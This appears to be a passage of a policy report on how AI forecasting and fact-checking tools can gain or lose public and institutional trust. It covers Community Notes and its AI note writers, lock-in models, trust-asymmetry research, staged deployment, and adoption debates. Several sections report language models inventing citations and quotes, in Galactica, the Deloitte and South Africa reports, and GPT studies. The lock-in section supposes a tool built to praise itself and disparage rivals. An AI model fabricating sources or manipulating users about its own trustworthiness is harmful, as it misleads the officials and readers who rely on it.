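Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that more than half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website. Even fewer people would probably visit a page of Brier scores. Forethought expects that most people won't look up ratings of AI systems, however good the ratings are, and suggests designing the ratings for journalists and other opinion leaders. It compares them to weather satellites, which improve the forecasts used by people who never look at satellite data. Ratings can also reach people through a platform or browser they already use.

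Both routes depend on an intermediary who understands the scores. A journalist who reports that AI beats human forecasters may leave out the confidence interval. People with poor records have a motive to call the ratings biased, and Forethought warns that they might launch rival ratings. Still, a developer who wants public trust can start by letting journalists and experts test the tool themselves, since there are far fewer of them than citizens.

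### Community Notes

Community Notes, the correction system on X, shows how long a new source can take to become established. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Twitter, as X was then called, opened an American pilot named Birdwatch on January 25, 2021. After 45 weeks, 2,558 people had written 15,368 notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the company chose which to display. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable, a rule that an organized group could exploit. The new algorithm predicted each rating as

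μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, fᵤ is her viewpoint and fₙ is the note's slant. The remaining term, iₙ, is the part of the note's helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. The algorithm estimated these values from the ratings, and Twitter treated a note as helpful if iₙ was at least 0.40.

Suppose 20 left-leaning raters call a note helpful and four right-leaning raters reject it. The note has 83% approval, but the raters' viewpoints fully explain the split. A second note has 75% approval on both sides. The algorithm ranks the second note higher, although the first would win a simple vote.

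In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter surveyed users who had seen misleading posts with or without a note. Notes that scored well made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post, and the effect did not differ significantly by party. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful. In an earlier survey, switching to this kind of algorithm had raised perceived helpfulness by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats.

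Twitter began showing notes to ordinary users in late 2022, almost two years after the pilot started, and released them internationally in phases in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, about four years after the pilot, Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar system. TikTok and YouTube have also adopted versions. Meta's choice is only weak evidence that the public trusted notes, since the company may have had other reasons.

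*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes on contentious political issues rarely reach consensus, so requiring agreement across viewpoints can keep a correct note from appearing. A claim checker for AI policy that used the same rule might publish least on the most partisan disputes. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that even when a note is published, the account does not necessarily lose followers.

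Notes also arrive late. Chuai and colleagues compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not, using data from October 2022 to June 2024. A note cut the reposts made after it appeared by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9%. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, while half of the reposts an average post received in its first 36 hours came within the first 6.25 hours. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared within two hours.

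### AI writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. X accepted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. The newsletter Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes the public saw in the first three weeks of May 2026.

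X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes shown that June, and the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. Both figures come from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X labelled the AI notes as AI-written. On a scale from 0 to 100, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten points higher than the human notes, and right-leaning raters scored them about one point higher. The raters had volunteered to judge notes, so the general public may react differently.

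AI writers have increased the supply of Community Notes more than they have sped the notes up. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* studied notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Most never got enough ratings for a verdict. Among those that did, the median wait after submission was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. Faster writing can't remove that wait while people do the rating, and human rating may be part of why readers accept the notes.

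AI accounts went from writing none of the visible notes to writing half of them in about eight months. They could rise so fast because each account didn't have to win the public's trust on its own. Readers saw their notes in a familiar place, after the notes had passed the same test as human ones. An institution that wants the public to trust epistemic AI in 2030 could therefore start building the test now, with human judges and writers, and add AI when it is good enough.

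### What an early start is worth

Finnveden argues that a longer history may give the first trusted source a "semi-permanent advantage". A rival can quickly copy software but not five years of public judgements. A head start alone matters less over time, though. A claim checker with a three-year record looks much better tested than one with a one-year record, but seven years later their records are ten and eight years long, and few people would care about the difference.

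A source's lead lasts longer when it helps the source gain more trust. Li and Bakker's experiment shows this on a small scale. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both human and AI notes, about two thirds of the human notes came first. Earlier notes get more exposure, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and 18.0% of human notes reached the public, compared with 13.1% of AI notes. But when Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher.

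### Trust lock-in

Forethought describes two ways a tool could keep trust it doesn't deserve. Someone with an agenda could present a slanted tool as neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool could win users before better ones exist. Its owner would then have a commercial reason to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals. People who relied on it to judge which sources to trust would be unlikely to discover the problem.

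In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model of competition between technologies with increasing returns, meaning that they become more valuable as more people use them. A claim checker could have increasing returns because, with more users, more people would rate its corrections and more journalists would cite them.

Suppose new users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two claim checkers, A and B. Half of them prefer A's style and get 10 points of value from A and 6 from B. For the other half, the values are reversed. Each existing user adds 0.5 points to a tool's value. At first, everyone picks the tool whose style they prefer. Once A is nine users ahead, its lead is worth 4.5 points. Someone who prefers B's style then gets 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 points from A's style and lead, compared with 10 from B's style, so she picks A, and so does everyone after her.

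If A needs a lead of a to win all later users, B needs a lead of b, and A starts k users ahead, A's chance of winning is

(k + b) / (a + b)

for any k between −b and a. With equally good tools, a and b are both 9. If B is better and gives everyone three extra points, A needs a lead of 15 and B a lead of only 3. The table shows A's chance of winning after it has had the market to itself for a while.

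| A's head start | Equally good tools | B better by 3 points | B better, and the tools share half of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% | 15% |
| 5 users | 78% | 44% | 29% |
| 15 users | 100% | 100% | 59% |

With a head start of 15 users, A, the worse tool, is certain to win in the third column. The example also assumes that users can tell B is better. If they can't, the extra three points don't affect their choices, and A's chances are those in the second column.

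The model leaves out things that would weaken lock-in, such as users changing their minds or someone else choosing for them. Meta, for example, dropped professional fact-checkers in the United States even though they had a longer history than Community Notes. Increasing returns are also stronger for some tools than for others. A forecaster doesn't become more accurate because more people consult it, and a ministry can score it directly. A public claim checker depends more on what other people believe, and Forethought considers lock-in the central concern for tools that track misinformation.

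### Whether someone has to be first

Forethought replies that some tool will get the first-mover advantage anyway, so it isn't clear that developing tools earlier makes bad lock-in more likely. If the people who worry about lock-in hold back, someone less careful may be first. Forethought also thinks responsible groups currently have an advantage that they may lose. Building a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgement and expertise, but once AI can do the development, anyone with enough computing power could build a strong one.

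This is a good reason for a careful developer to enter early, but a poor reason to speed up the whole category. Suppose a mediocre claim checker would launch in 2028 and a much better one in 2029, when a stronger language model becomes available. A general subsidy might bring the first launch forward to 2027 without affecting the second, which has to wait for the model. The mediocre tool would then be on the market for two years before the better one arrived, instead of one. A subsidy restricted to tools that outsiders can inspect would avoid some of this danger.

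Even a careful developer's first tool will probably be worse than what is possible three years later. Users could become as attached to it as they would to a careless developer's tool, and this could keep them from switching to a better successor. An honest early tool therefore has to be easy to inspect and to stop using.

### Open auditing and easy switching

Forethought recommends letting outsiders examine how a tool works and measure what it does, so that people can use evidence to settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. It suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money focus on evaluating other people's tools, which could cost less than building their own.

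Community Notes shows what such openness can achieve. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so Indicator and others could count how many notes came from AI. Publishing the data didn't stop a few accounts from becoming dominant, and X's owner, Elon Musk, can still change the system. In February 2025, after notes had contradicted some of his claims, he said that governments and the media were gaming it and that he was working to "fix" it.

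An audit also has to measure accuracy, because X trains part of the Community Writer on what people previously found helpful, and people can find a false note helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, but it appeared in 2024, before AI writers joined. Independent fact-checkers would need to repeat the test on a random sample of AI notes.

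Easy switching reduces the value of a head start. In the last column of the table, the two claim checkers share some of their ratings, so each user of one adds 0.25 points to the other. A then needs a lead of 29 users instead of 15 to shut out the better tool. Browsers and social networks could also let people change claim checkers without losing their settings, or show two side by side.

Another way to help newcomers is to make old records count for less. X sets an AI writer's daily limit mainly by its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that count. Notes with too few ratings usually don't count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. The calculation covers only the last 14 days, so a writer can't rely on last year's record to keep a high limit. Newcomers still have to pass an entry test on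 50 notes, and access to the largest supply of posts requires a longer record.

A ministry can avoid lock-in more easily than the public can. If it keeps its own questions, outcomes and analysts' forecasts in a form that any vendor's system can use, it can run a rival system alongside its current forecaster and switch if the rival proves more accurate.

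## How a premature launch can cost trust

Premature deployment can also leave people with too little trust, if an early tool fails so publicly that they refuse to use its better successors. Suppose the ministry starts showing its AI forecaster's answers to the minister in June 2027. The forecaster gives a 5% chance that a neighbouring country will close its border, the minister makes no plans, and the border closes. Newspapers report that the minister trusted a chatbot, and commentators blame AI forecasting in general, not just this product. The ministry then bans AI forecasts from its briefings. By 2029 a much better system is on sale, but no official wants to propose it because they remember the border closure.

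Any of these steps might not happen. The error could stay private, critics could blame only the vendor, or the minister could change how the office uses the tool instead of cancelling it. But even a very good forecaster will almost certainly produce an embarrassing miss at some point. If a perfectly calibrated system gives each of 20 unrelated events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them happens. A minister who hasn't warned people to expect such misses will struggle to explain one.

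### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The best-known evidence that trust is fragile comes from a 1993 paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic. About 100 people read 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant, some good, such as careful record keeping, and some bad, such as poor record keeping. They rated how much each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and the bad news had the larger effect.

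Slovic published only the share of people who chose the most extreme ratings. In *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, Eiser and White (2006) report a re-analysis that used all the ratings. On a scale from −7 to +7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. If these effects simply added up, three pieces of good news would roughly offset two pieces of bad news, but they may not, since people judged each item separately and were only predicting their own reactions. Still, this difference is much milder than the popular idea that one mistake destroys trust permanently.

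Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But many people already disliked nuclear power before Slovic's study, so the bad news may have had a larger effect because it confirmed what they thought. Eiser and White tested this by describing 12 events as having happened in either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had more effect than good news for nuclear power, but less for pharmaceuticals. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, also found in two surveys that people's initial trust influenced how they reacted to news.

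Existing attitudes can survive even a disaster. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and surveyed the same people again afterward. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well. By analogy, an AI forecaster's public failure might change few minds among officials who like AI, but harden the opposition of those who don't. That could end a project that needs both groups to agree.

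The effect on trust also depends on the kind of mistake and whether anyone hides it. In another experiment that Eiser and White describe, 64 people rated eight invented events at a nuclear plant. The events varied in whether the managers raised an alarm, whether they were right, and whether they were open about it. A false alarm that the managers admitted raised trust more than a correct alarm did. Trust fell most when the managers missed a real danger and concealed it, and much less when they admitted the miss.

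A ministry can apply the point about openness directly by publishing its forecaster's mistakes before a newspaper finds them. The point about false alarms could tempt a vendor to make the forecaster exaggerate dangers. That would make its forecasts less well calibrated, and Eiser and White warn that people who tolerate one false alarm may not tolerate several.

Eiser and White also found some evidence that people blame a whole category for one member's mistake. When a particular doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in doctors in general fell too, though by less than trust in that doctor. All these experiments used invented events and human managers, and Eiser and White called the results preliminary. The experiments make it plausible that one forecaster's failure would reduce trust in others, but they can't show by how much.

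### Four public failures

The Policy Analysis Market lost its support within about a day, before it had produced any public forecasts. This Pentagon-funded prediction market covered military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight countries, mostly in the Middle East. The economist Robin Hanson recounts in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that two senators complained on July 28, 2003, that people would be able to bet on terrorist attacks. One of them, Ron Wyden, called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003). The secretary of defense cancelled the project the next morning.

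Hanson, who helped design the market, calls the accusation false and says nobody in Congress asked whether the team could drop the offending parts. But a sample screen on the market's website had listed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as possible subjects. Econlib (2005) describes a later paper in which Hanson found that better-informed journalists had been more favourable to the market. He had a stake in that result, and in any case the informed coverage came too late to save the market.

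The office that ran the project was already in trouble. Looney explains that it had also proposed searching commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism, and Congress had moved to scale that program back. The head of the office resigned the day after the market was canceled, and all the office's research ended two months later. Because the office was already in trouble, it is hard to say how much of this the market caused.

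Google Flu Trends lasted far longer, and its errors are much better documented. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, based on people's searches. Official counts took about two weeks to arrive. Engineers had picked, from 50 million search terms, those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some of the terms tracked winter rather than flu. The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google then revised the system.

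The revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the official ones. In later testing, the revised version's average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from old official data. Changes to Google's search engine may have contributed. In 2012, for example, it started suggesting diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which could have increased searches about flu without any increase in flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

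The searches were still useful. Combining Google's estimates with the old official data cut the average error to 0.23 points, about a quarter less than with the official data alone. A government that had dismissed search data because of the headlines would have missed that improvement.

Meta's Galactica was a language model for scientists, trained partly on 48 million papers. Meta put a public demo online in November 2022 and advertised that Galactica could summarize research and solve math problems. Users soon found that it also produced convincing falsehoods, and Meta removed the demo after three days. Some critics blamed large language models in general. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, said that big technology companies had a blind spot about the models' limitations.

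Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica was a research project and that people had wrongly expected a product that could write their papers. She also said Galactica invented things less often than other models. If she is right, the expectations Meta set did more damage than the model's error rate.

The Deloitte case concerns a consultant's report rather than a tool that a government had chosen. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalizes jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The report came out in July 2025, and by August critics had noticed that it cited nonexistent papers. It also contained an invented quote from a court judgment. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government,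 admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte had admitted using AI and that a corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that a deputy secretary called the allegations serious and wanted an answer the same day. She also demanded a check of every reference and a "personal assurance" that the final report would be correct. The department kept the report, and Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract, according to CFO Dive. Even after the references were corrected, Chris Rudge, the academic who first spotted the errors, complained to the press that the new version sometimes replaced one invented source with five or six others (quoted by NDTV), which raises the question of what the original claims were based on.

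In these four cases, measured accuracy had little to do with how quickly each project collapsed. The market that had never made a public forecast was shut down in a day, while Google kept publishing flu estimates for about two years after the headlines about its errors. A ministry that tests only accuracy before a launch would miss some of the most likely causes of a scandal, such as an offensive question or an exaggerated advertisement.

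### Losing a product, a sponsor or a category

Losing one product does little to weaken the case for early deployment if another can replace it. Losing a sponsor is worse, because a new sponsor may have to raise money and repeat the approvals. The objection is strongest if a failure discredits epistemic AI as a whole, because people would then not use even an excellent successor.

| Case | Product | Sponsor | Category |
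|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market | Ended within a day | The office lost all its research within about two months | US intelligence agencies opened a classified market in 2010 |
| Google Flu Trends | Ended in 2015 | Google stopped publishing flu estimates | Flu forecasting continued, some of it with search data |
| Galactica | Public demonstration ended after three days | Meta released another language model three months later | ChatGPT attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months |
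| Deloitte report | Corrected version replaced the original | Deloitte gave a partial refund | Consultants and governments kept using AI |

None of the four failures permanently destroyed its product category. The clearest example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts, and OpenAI said so in its announcement. But millions of people found it useful for tasks where an invented fact did little harm or was easy to spot.

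Later evidence of fabrication did not stop the growth either. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%. A 2025 study found that GPT-4o still invented about 20% and did worse on obscure topics. Newer models may do better, but people were already using these widely.

People can also return to using AI after a failure without learning to check its output. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, six months after the Deloitte refund made international news, because at least six of its 67 academic references did not exist. This failure to check AI output delayed plans for an AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator. In June, KPMG withdrew a report on AI after UBS, the NHS and others said its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG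 pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, attributed the errors to AI.

These episodes suggest that governments and their consultants have trusted general chatbots too much rather than too little. The new rules so far are milder than a ban. According to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, Canada now requires bidders to disclose how they plan to use AI, after a second Deloitte report, written for Newfoundland and Labrador, turned out to contain fake citations.

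Chatbots had advantages that a ministry's forecaster would lack. Anyone could try one again the next day for free, see the benefit in their own work, and switch to another company's if it disappointed them. A forecaster may depend on a single official's support, and its benefits are harder to see, which makes it closer to the Policy Analysis Market.

Prediction markets returned to the US government seven years later, on a classified network and with points instead of money. The scandal was probably one reason for these changes, though it isn't clear how much it contributed to the delay. Outside government, prediction markets hardly suffered. *Toward A Bettor Future* (IEEE Spectrum, August 2003) noted that similar markets had forecast other events for years, and it predicted that they would survive.

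There is less evidence on how to repair trust than on how people lose it. The experiments with the nuclear plant suggest that admitting a mistake limits the loss of trust, but they measured reactions to single events and didn't follow people long enough to see whether trust returned. Eiser and White argue that trust can return after repeated good behaviour, partly by analogy with computer tournaments in which forgiving strategies did well. That is a reasonable guess about people in general, but we can't infer from it how long a ministry would take to reverse a ban on a forecaster.

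Even a temporary loss of trust can harm the ministry. A three-year ban beginning in June 2027 would end in June 2030, five months after the decision the forecaster was meant to inform.

### Staged deployment

People who favour early deployment can reply that an institution should introduce a tool in stages, so that most errors happen when the stakes are low. Waiting is not always safer. If the ministry waited until late 2029 and then rushed in an excellent forecaster, its staff would have to use it on an important decision before they knew how it failed.

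Limited access protects a tool's reputation only if the limits hold. Community Notes is an encouraging example, because Twitter replaced an exploitable rule for selecting notes during the pilot, before ordinary users saw any notes. In February 2023, Meta required researchers to apply for access to Llama, the language model that followed Galactica, but someone leaked it online about a week later.

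The ministry could use four stages. The tests and numbers here are illustrative.

| Stage | Entry test | Stopping rule | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow use | The tool has security approval, and a senior official has read the planned questions | It exposes a confidential question, or its Brier score is at least 0.05 worse than the analysts' after 126 questions | Head of the analysis team |
| Low-stakes advice | Its score is about as good as the analysts', and staff have a list of its known errors | Two invented facts reach finished documents in one month | Manager of the team using it |
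| Advice beside a human forecast | Staff catch at least four in five errors planted in an exercise | Over 50 questions, analysts make their forecasts worse by revising them after seeing the tool's | Official who chairs the weekly meeting |
| Standing role | The revisions make forecasts better, and the office can work for a week without the tool | It does worse than analysts on a regular sample of questions for two quarters in a row | Senior official who controls the budget and can suspend the tool |

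During shadow use, nobody making a decision sees the tool's answers. This period would last about six months if the ministry takes three months to ask the 126 questions and the last ones take another three to resolve. The ministry gets a track record and a first list of errors. If the tool gives a 5% chance to a border closure that then happens, the minister has not relied on that forecast, so there is much less to report.

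Shadow use also makes some forecasts easier to score. Suppose the tool gives a 60% chance of a medicine shortage. If the ministry responds by ordering more and there is no shortage, the forecast looks worse than it was. In shadow use, the forecast can't change what the ministry does, so this problem doesn't arise. The ministry could therefore keep some questions in shadow use even after it moves to later stages.

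But staff can't develop habits of reliance through shadow use. An analyst has little reason to check an answer that won't affect anything, and she isn't tempted to accept it because a memo is due in ten minutes. After three years of shadow use, a ministry could have a forecaster with an excellent record and still not know whether its staff would use the forecasts well.

Staff begin to learn those habits by using low-stakes advice. The office might ask whether another department will answer a letter by Friday, or whether a committee will postpone its hearing, and plan its week accordingly. A mistake wastes a few hours. The manager can see whether analysts check the answers and report errors. Staff may behave differently when more is at stake, though, and they could even learn to be careless because early mistakes do so little harm.

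The forecast then goes into memos on important decisions, next to a forecast that an analyst made before seeing it. If the two differ widely, the analyst explains why and may revise hers. Scoring both versions of her forecast shows whether the tool improves her judgement and on which subjects she was right to overrule it. It can't show whether the office would notice a bad forecast from the tool without an analyst's forecast to compare it with.

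A stopping rule at this stage will sometimes stop a good tool. Suppose seeing the tool's forecast improves the analysts' Brier score by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. In a batch of 50 independent questions, the analysts' average score would still get worse about 24% of the time. Stopping should therefore mean going back a stage to look for the cause, which is also easier to explain to a newspaper than a cancellation.

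A rule based on patterns of error can flag a problem much sooner than one based on average scores. If Google had decided to investigate whenever its flu estimates were too high for eight weeks in a row, it would have had to investigate before the headlines of February 2013. Chance could also trigger such a rule, especially since errors tend to be similar from one week to the next, but an unnecessary investigation does little harm.

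In a standing role, officials have to consult the tool on certain decisions and record how they responded. Only this stage shows whether good habits last through staff changes, new versions of the tool and several years of success. Analysts should keep forecasting a sample of the questions themselves, so that they keep the skill and the office still has a baseline to compare the tool against. A ministry that regulates AI has another reason to require that the office can work without the tool, because officials who depend on a company's product may hesitate to restrict that company. Even this stage won't reveal errors that occur only in very rare situations.

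Whoever holds the standing role needs the power to suspend the tool, and it may help to give an outsider that power too. In Slovic's study, the news that a local board had the authority to close the nuclear plant raised trust more than any other good news about the plant. An outside panel with similar authority over a forecaster might reassure people who would not believe the ministry's own scores.

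The Policy Analysis Market also planned to start small. It was going to give 100 testers $100 each in September 2003 and open to the public four months later, but politicians objected to the idea itself before the first tester could trade. None of these tests would have prevented that, which is why the entry test for shadow use also has the questions read by a senior official who will have to defend them in public. That official should see the website too.

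If the ministry starts shadow use of the tool in January 2027, it could move to low-stakes advice in July, put its forecasts beside human ones in January 2028, and give it a standing role in January 2029. That leaves a year before the ministry's decision, which is enough time to repeat any one of the earlier stages if something goes wrong.

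## Whether language models shorten the lead time

The staged schedule allows two years between the ministry's first shadow forecasts and a standing role for the tool. Much of the evidence that institutions need that long comes from older technologies, such as a diagnostic program that could take up 100 minutes of a doctor's day. Language models are easier to obtain and use, so epistemic AI may need less lead time than those technologies did.

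### Adoption by people and by firms

Generative AI has spread through the American public faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming measured each technology's adoption from the launch of its first mass-market product. Their early figures show that nearly 40% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The internet took two years to reach 20%, and the PC took three.

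The latest edition of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) puts use at 45% in late 2024 and confirms the ranking. The same researchers' quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), puts it at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026.

The comparison favours AI because people could use ChatGPT on a phone or computer they already owned, while early PC users had to buy an expensive machine. But a ministry's analysts already have computers, so they would have the same advantage.

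Many people use generative AI only lightly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Bick and colleagues estimate that in late 2024 it assisted with 1 to 7% of all working hours and saved 1.4% of them.

AI use is less common among firms than among individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau's survey. In a separate survey that November, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. By July 2026 the Census figure had risen to about 22%. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031, although adoption that follows an S-shaped curve usually speeds up before the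 midpoint. Most firms are small, so the figure is a poor measure of AI use in large organizations.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of respondents reported that AI had any effect on earnings. Some of the others may still be paying for the training and new procedures that come before a gain. McKinsey's respondents aren't a random sample, so the figure can't be compared directly with the Census figure, and a policy office has no earnings to measure. Still, the gap between using AI and earning more from it is a reason not to assume that organizations that use AI have deeply changed how they work.

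### The "normal technology" dispute

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate the invention of a method, its development into products, the decision to use a product, and the wider changes in workplaces and laws that make it valuable. Faster progress in AI methods directly speeds up only invention. The later stages depend on developers, users and institutions, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to be slow even if models keep improving quickly.

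Much of their evidence concerns decisions in which mistakes can do serious harm. They had listed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check, as a tool from the medical software company Epic showed. The tool predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat it. This made the tool look accurate on past records, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

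They also doubt that organizations can learn in parallel. Much of what an office knows is unwritten, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing the rest with an AI company. Each office may therefore have to learn through its own trial and error.

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. To adopt a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire IT specialists and train its doctors. A doctor can ask ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan without any of this. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It adds that AI can have large effects without being adopted quickly across the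 whole economy, because the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and the military.

The figure for doctors depends heavily on the survey question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Similarly, AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, but Gallup later found that 21% of public employees did.

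Even the higher figures are for people consulting a chatbot on their own. That may improve an official's advice the same day, and it is evidence that language models can get around slow purchasing. But private use gives the office no scored record or shared list of errors, and perhaps nobody will know which parts of a memo came from the chatbot.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded in the guide that AI companies can now release new capabilities to everyone at once, which "probably made diffusion slightly faster". They still insist that having access to a tool is different from using it. They also criticize a popular chart of ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because the number had apparently grown only to 200 million a year later. It later rose to 1.2 billion, so the slowdown was temporary.

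In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), both camps expected AI to spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if such systems were in use within ten years. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. On either side's estimates, the ministry would probably do most of its preparation for January 2030 while adoption was still gradual.

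Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent work treats slow institutions as a problem to solve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace, but they say that finding a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, for example, they ask whether regulators could speed up testing. The fifth premise, that part of the lead time can't be shortened later, holds only for delays that no such reform can remove.

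Ordinary experience may do less to spread AI forecasters than it did to spread chatbots. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes people watching early adopters, trying a tool themselves and keeping it if it helps. People can judge a chatbot's edit of an email within a minute, but they can't judge a forecast that quickly.

Better models may not make the benefit much more obvious either. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events, because teams with simple software can already predict most of what is predictable. The rough equality between AI and human forecasters in 2026 fits this prediction. If it holds, an office's main reasons to switch would be speed and cost, which matter less for its few most important decisions.

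### The lead time, component by component

Language models affect each part of the ministry's lead time differently. The table compares them with older kinds of forecasting and advisory software.

| Component | Effect of language models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Shorten it greatly | Staff can open a chatbot in a browser on the day of its release |
| Data entry | Shorten it greatly | The model can read existing documents, so staff need not fill in forms |
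| Training | Shorten it for basic use | Staff can ask questions in ordinary language, but they still have to learn when to doubt the answers |
| Explanation | Shorten the wait for reasons, but not the work of checking them | The model gives reasons on request, and those reasons may be persuasive but wrong |
| Integration work | Shorten part of it | AI can write software and draft procedures, but people still have to agree to new routines |
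| Authorization | Could go either way | AI can prepare the paperwork, but agents that read websites and models that change often give reviewers more to check |
| Incentives | Mostly leave them | Officials can experiment privately, but they may still get blame for failures and little credit for prevented mistakes |
| Failure learning | Lengthen it, unless AI also helps with the checking | Errors are fluent, vary between users and change with each version |
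| Scored questions | Shorten the work, but not the wait for results | One system can answer hundreds of questions a day, although related questions add little evidence |
| Long-range outcomes | Leave them | A forecast about 2032 has no final score until 2032 |

The time an office needs for data entry has shrunk the most. AAPHelp and MYCIN needed someone to type in each patient's findings, whereas a language model could read the doctor's notes. This removes one of the main practical reasons hospitals gave up on accurate programs, so a similar tool would probably enter routine use faster today than those cases suggest.

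Explanations have a more mixed effect. Officials who distrusted a bare probability from a crowd can ask a language model why its forecast is 7% and what would change it. But the reasons it gives may not be what produced the number, and a convincing explanation can lead officials to trust the forecaster before it has a track record. The ministry could therefore start using the tool regularly much sooner but take just as long to learn to rely on it appropriately.

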